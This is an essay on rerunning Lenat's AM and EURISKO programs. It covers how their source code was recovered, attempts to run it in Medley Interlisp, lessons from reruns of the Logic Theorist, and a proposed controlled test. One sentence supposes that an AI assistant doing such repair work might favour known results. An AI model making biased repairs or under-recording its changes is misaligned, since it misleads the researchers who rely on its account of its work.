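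More than twenty years later, a participant in the discussion of *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* found almost no follow-up to Lenat's program. They knew that Haase claimed to have improved on EURISKO and that Yudkowsky disagreed, but they couldn't find Haase's thesis online.

### What a successful rebuild would prove

If someone wrote a new AM from the thesis and it found primes while running unattended, this would show that a program of this kind can find them without human help. Lenat could still have helped his own program in 1976, even if it didn't need the help, so the result wouldn't show that his program found primes on its own.

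Anyone who rebuilds one of these programs also knows what it is supposed to find. Ritchie and Hanna could not have rebuilt AM from Lenat's text alone, so a rebuilder has to make many small choices that the text leaves out. Someone who keeps adjusting those choices until the new program finds the primes is guiding it, even if the final run is unattended.

A rebuild might also reach the right result by a different route. Lenat attributes AM's primes to the rule about extreme outputs. Haase attributes them to a rule that forms a new concept where two others overlap, in this case factorizations and pairs. A new program with only one of these rules might find the primes but provide no evidence about the other rule.

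Rebuilds are more useful for comparing versions of the new program. If it finds primes in 25 of 30 runs with its heuristics and 24 of 30 without them, the heuristics probably contribute little to finding primes in that program. This would be a good reason to doubt that they contributed much in AM. But only the original code can show what rules AM had.

### How the original code came back

For decades there was no public copy of either program. AM's absence was odd, because Lenat had named its files in his thesis and told readers, "So if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" He was much more protective of EURISKO. When people asked later, he said he had kept no copy of either program.

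In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the Lisp programmer White_Flame describes finding the files. White_Flame was chatting with a friend on 24 November 2023 about how Lenat's attitude to sharing had changed, then reread the passage in the thesis and searched for the file names. The search led to SAILDART, an online archive of Stanford's AI laboratory created by Bruce Baumgart, where Lenat's directories held files for AM, EURISKO and Traveller. Earlier searches had missed them because they were password-protected until Lenat's death.

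The AM files are not an exact copy of the thesis program. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame explains that one of the original files now exists as two, and that another, CON6, is much newer than the rest. Its name suggests that CON6 holds the concepts. If so, it probably also holds many of the heuristics, since Lenat attached them to the concepts. Anyone running the newest files could be testing heuristics that Lenat changed after he finished the thesis.

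The archive also has older versions of CON6. These may be more valuable than a working copy of AM, because comparing them could show which rules Lenat added, dropped or rewrote, and when. Until now, the main evidence on whether he fitted the rules to the results has been his memory. Reading the code could also show which rule led AM to supersets, without the need to run it.

Less is certain about EURISKO. White_Flame wrote that the code "certainly looks like it might be complete", but before anyone involved had tried to run it. The Traveller files are in the same area as EURISKO's and are harder to separate than AM's. It is unclear from the write-up whether the Traveller files include the whole battle simulator, the starting fleet and all 146 units that Lenat and his colleagues entered.

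### What people have run since

By early 2024, a programmer using the name seveno4 had run EURISKO in Medley Interlisp. Medley, the last version of the Lisp system that Xerox developed at its Palo Alto research centre, descends from the Interlisp-D that Lenat used. Volunteers, including some of the original developers, have adapted it to modern computers. White_Flame reports that EURISKO ran in Medley "with almost no changes".

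Sengul (2024), writing on behalf of the group behind Medley in *The Medley Interlisp Revival*, is slightly more cautious. The group had shown that both AM and EURISKO would load with minimal changes, and was still documenting the steps needed to make them usable.

Anyone can now download Lenat's EURISKO code from seveno4's repository. The instructions explain how to compile, load and run it, but include no output from a run. Neither White_Flame nor Sengul reports that anyone has reproduced one of Lenat's results.

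Getting a program to start does not replicate its results. EURISKO could run for an hour and then stop because a file is missing, or run for a week and find nothing of interest. It could also print what looks like one of the old discoveries only because the answer was already in the saved files.

Some of the original results may also depend on the speed of Lenat's computer. AM gave each task a limited number of seconds, and a modern machine does far more work in a second. A rerun with the original limits would therefore search much further on every task. A fair comparison would have to limit the number of steps instead.

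Lenat said that the bug behind the slow equality test EURISKO discovered was fixed immediately, so Medley, a later version of the same system, presumably contains the fix. EURISKO might still suggest running the fast test first, but the change would no longer save time.

### How researchers reran the Logic Theorist

Work on an even older program, the Logic Theorist, shows what a careful rerun involves. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created it in 1955–56 to prove theorems in logic, and some people regard it as the first AI program. In a famous 1957 result, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell.

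Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, started from a version of the Logic Theorist that the RAND Corporation published in 1963. He and a colleague transcribed the listing, and he wrote a new interpreter for its language, IPL-V. Over 99% of the Logic Theorist code he ran was original. The program proved 16 of the 23 theorems he tried.

The hardest stage came after the program had stopped crashing. It failed to prove some simple theorems, and Shrager couldn't tell whether this was a bug or normal for a program that tries things and gives up. He eventually traced the fault to his version of a routine for copying lists. His code matched the manual, but a set of punched cards from 1962 showed that the real routine worked differently. Changing one line fixed it. Bugs will probably be even harder to tell from normal behaviour in EURISKO, because a discovery program has no list of theorems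 it should be able to prove.

Shrager concluded that the program now ran completely correctly. In a later paper with the same main title, *Executable Archaeology*, Moews and Shrager (2026) found that it didn't always produce valid proofs. The 1963 code contained a faulty rule for chaining statements together. Shrager's list of successes included a theorem that the Logic Theorist's creators had said the program could not prove. The program appeared to prove it only because of the faulty rule.

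The longer of the two proofs that Shrager printed has the same fault. The program starts from "P is equivalent to P" and "P implies (P or P)", and concludes that P is equivalent to "P or P", which is true but doesn't follow from those premises by a valid step. The same reasoning would lead from "P implies (P or Q)" to the false claim that P is equivalent to "P or Q". Shrager writes in his commentary that the program had established the implication in both directions, but its final proof uses only one. He seems to have supplied the other direction himself, reading more into the proof than it contained, even though the project was designed to check old claims.

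Moews and Shrager also ran the original design from 1956, which people had previously simulated only by hand. They compared three versions on the same 52 theorems:

| Version | Where it ran | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 design | New Python interpreter, 2026 | 40 |
| 1957 program | RAND's JOHNNIAC computer | 38, as published |
| 1963 version | Emulated IBM 7094, 2026 | 33, plus 2 doubtful |

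The 1956 code needed repairs before it would work. One routine substituted an expression into itself endlessly, and Moews had to rewrite parts of the chaining method. He also added a way to print proofs, because the original program could detect a proof but not display it. He and Shrager describe these changes and have published the repaired code.

The rerun's 40 does not exactly replicate the original 38, because the programs were different versions and the 1957 paper does not seem to state the limits on time and memory. The closest match came from running the 1963 program on the input from its original report. The output was almost identical, apart from effort counts and some memory addresses, and it was very similar on a separate system. This counts as a replicated result because the original code and input produce the published output, and the researchers explain the remaining differences.

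In *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*, Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026) reran Simon's Heuristic Compiler, a 1961 program that writes short programs. It exactly reproduced one of Simon's published examples but at first failed on another. The listing contained two descriptions of the routine it was supposed to write, and the program always tried the wrong one. When the researchers removed that description, the program produced exactly the published code.

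The three researchers reported the repair and explained why it was plausible. In a later listing, the numbers on the cards with the extra description suggested that Simon had added those cards afterwards. Readers can therefore decide whether to count this as a replication. The researchers also had Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, do much of the detailed work, so rerunning an old program may now take much less human effort. But an AI assistant that knows EURISKO's famous results could, like a person, make repairs that favour them, so it needs to record its changes just as carefully.

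### A test for EURISKO

Traveller is the best place to start, if enough of the files survive, because the simulator can score a fleet without asking anyone's opinion. A fair test could work like this:

1. Choose a dated snapshot of the files and publish it unchanged, together with a separate list of every repair and the reason for it.
2. Check the simulator by having the winning fleet of 1981 fight about twenty large conventional ships. Compare the losses in each exchange of fire with the ones Lenat published.
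3. Fix the length of a run and the definition of success in advance. A run might last for 10,000 battles, and succeed if its final fleet beats the conventional starting fleet in at least 90 of 100 new battles.
4. Run every version of the program below with the same 30 random seeds, which are starting values for its random choices. Publish all the runs, including the dull ones.
5. Keep a log outside the program, where the heuristics can't change it. Record every intervention, along with who made it and why.

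A snapshot from before the Traveller work would be much better for a rerun, because files from after July 1981 may already contain the rules that EURISKO formed while designing the winning fleet. A rerun from those files could therefore start with many of the answers. The creation dates in the units would help someone remove the later rules but not restore the ones Lenat deleted, so the starting set would still reflect his choices.

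At least five versions are worth comparing:

- EURISKO running unattended.
- EURISKO with scrambled heuristics, so that each rule's condition triggers a different rule's action.
- A simple program that makes random legal changes to a fleet and keeps the winner of each battle.
- EURISKO with a person who reviews its rules every 100 to 200 battles, roughly matching Lenat's reviews every 12 hours.
- The simple program with a person who sees the results equally often and can choose which fleets to keep.

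Thirty runs of each version would be enough to detect large differences. If a version succeeds in half of them, its true success rate is probably between about 32% and 68%. If it never succeeds, the true rate is probably below 10%. Distinguishing 50% from 60% would take several hundred runs of each version, but the four explanations predict larger differences.

The simulator scores only fleets, so blind judges would be useful for rating the general rules that EURISKO forms. The judges should see these rules mixed with rules from the scrambled version and rules written by experienced players, all in the same notation. Other judges could see the same rules labelled with their sources, to measure how much EURISKO's name affects the scores.

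If one explanation accounted for nearly everything, the results should look roughly like this:

| Explanation | EURISKO unattended | Scrambled heuristics or random changes | EURISKO with a person selecting rules | Judging of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real discoveries | Most runs succeed | Far fewer succeed | Success comes sooner but not much more often | EURISKO's rules beat the scrambled version's, even blind |
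| Steering | Few succeed | Few succeed | Many more succeed | Rules from the runs with a person score best |
| Helpful notation | Most succeed | Most succeed | Little improvement | EURISKO's rules and the scrambled version's score about the same |
| Selective reporting and over-reading | A few succeed among many failures | About as many succeed | Little improvement | Scores fall when judges don't know the source |

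Random changes might also succeed because the game was easy, so the notation explanation needs another test. Someone could describe the same ships and rules in a clumsier notation, for instance by merging many small slots into a few large blocks of code. If random changes then stopped working, the original notation would explain much of their success. If they still worked, the game was probably easy in any notation.

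The two versions with a person would test Lenat's 60/40 split more directly. If a person using random changes did as well as a person using EURISKO, even 40% would be too much credit for the program's heuristics. If every version failed, the most likely reason would be missing or badly repaired code, and the results would be very weak evidence about EURISKO.
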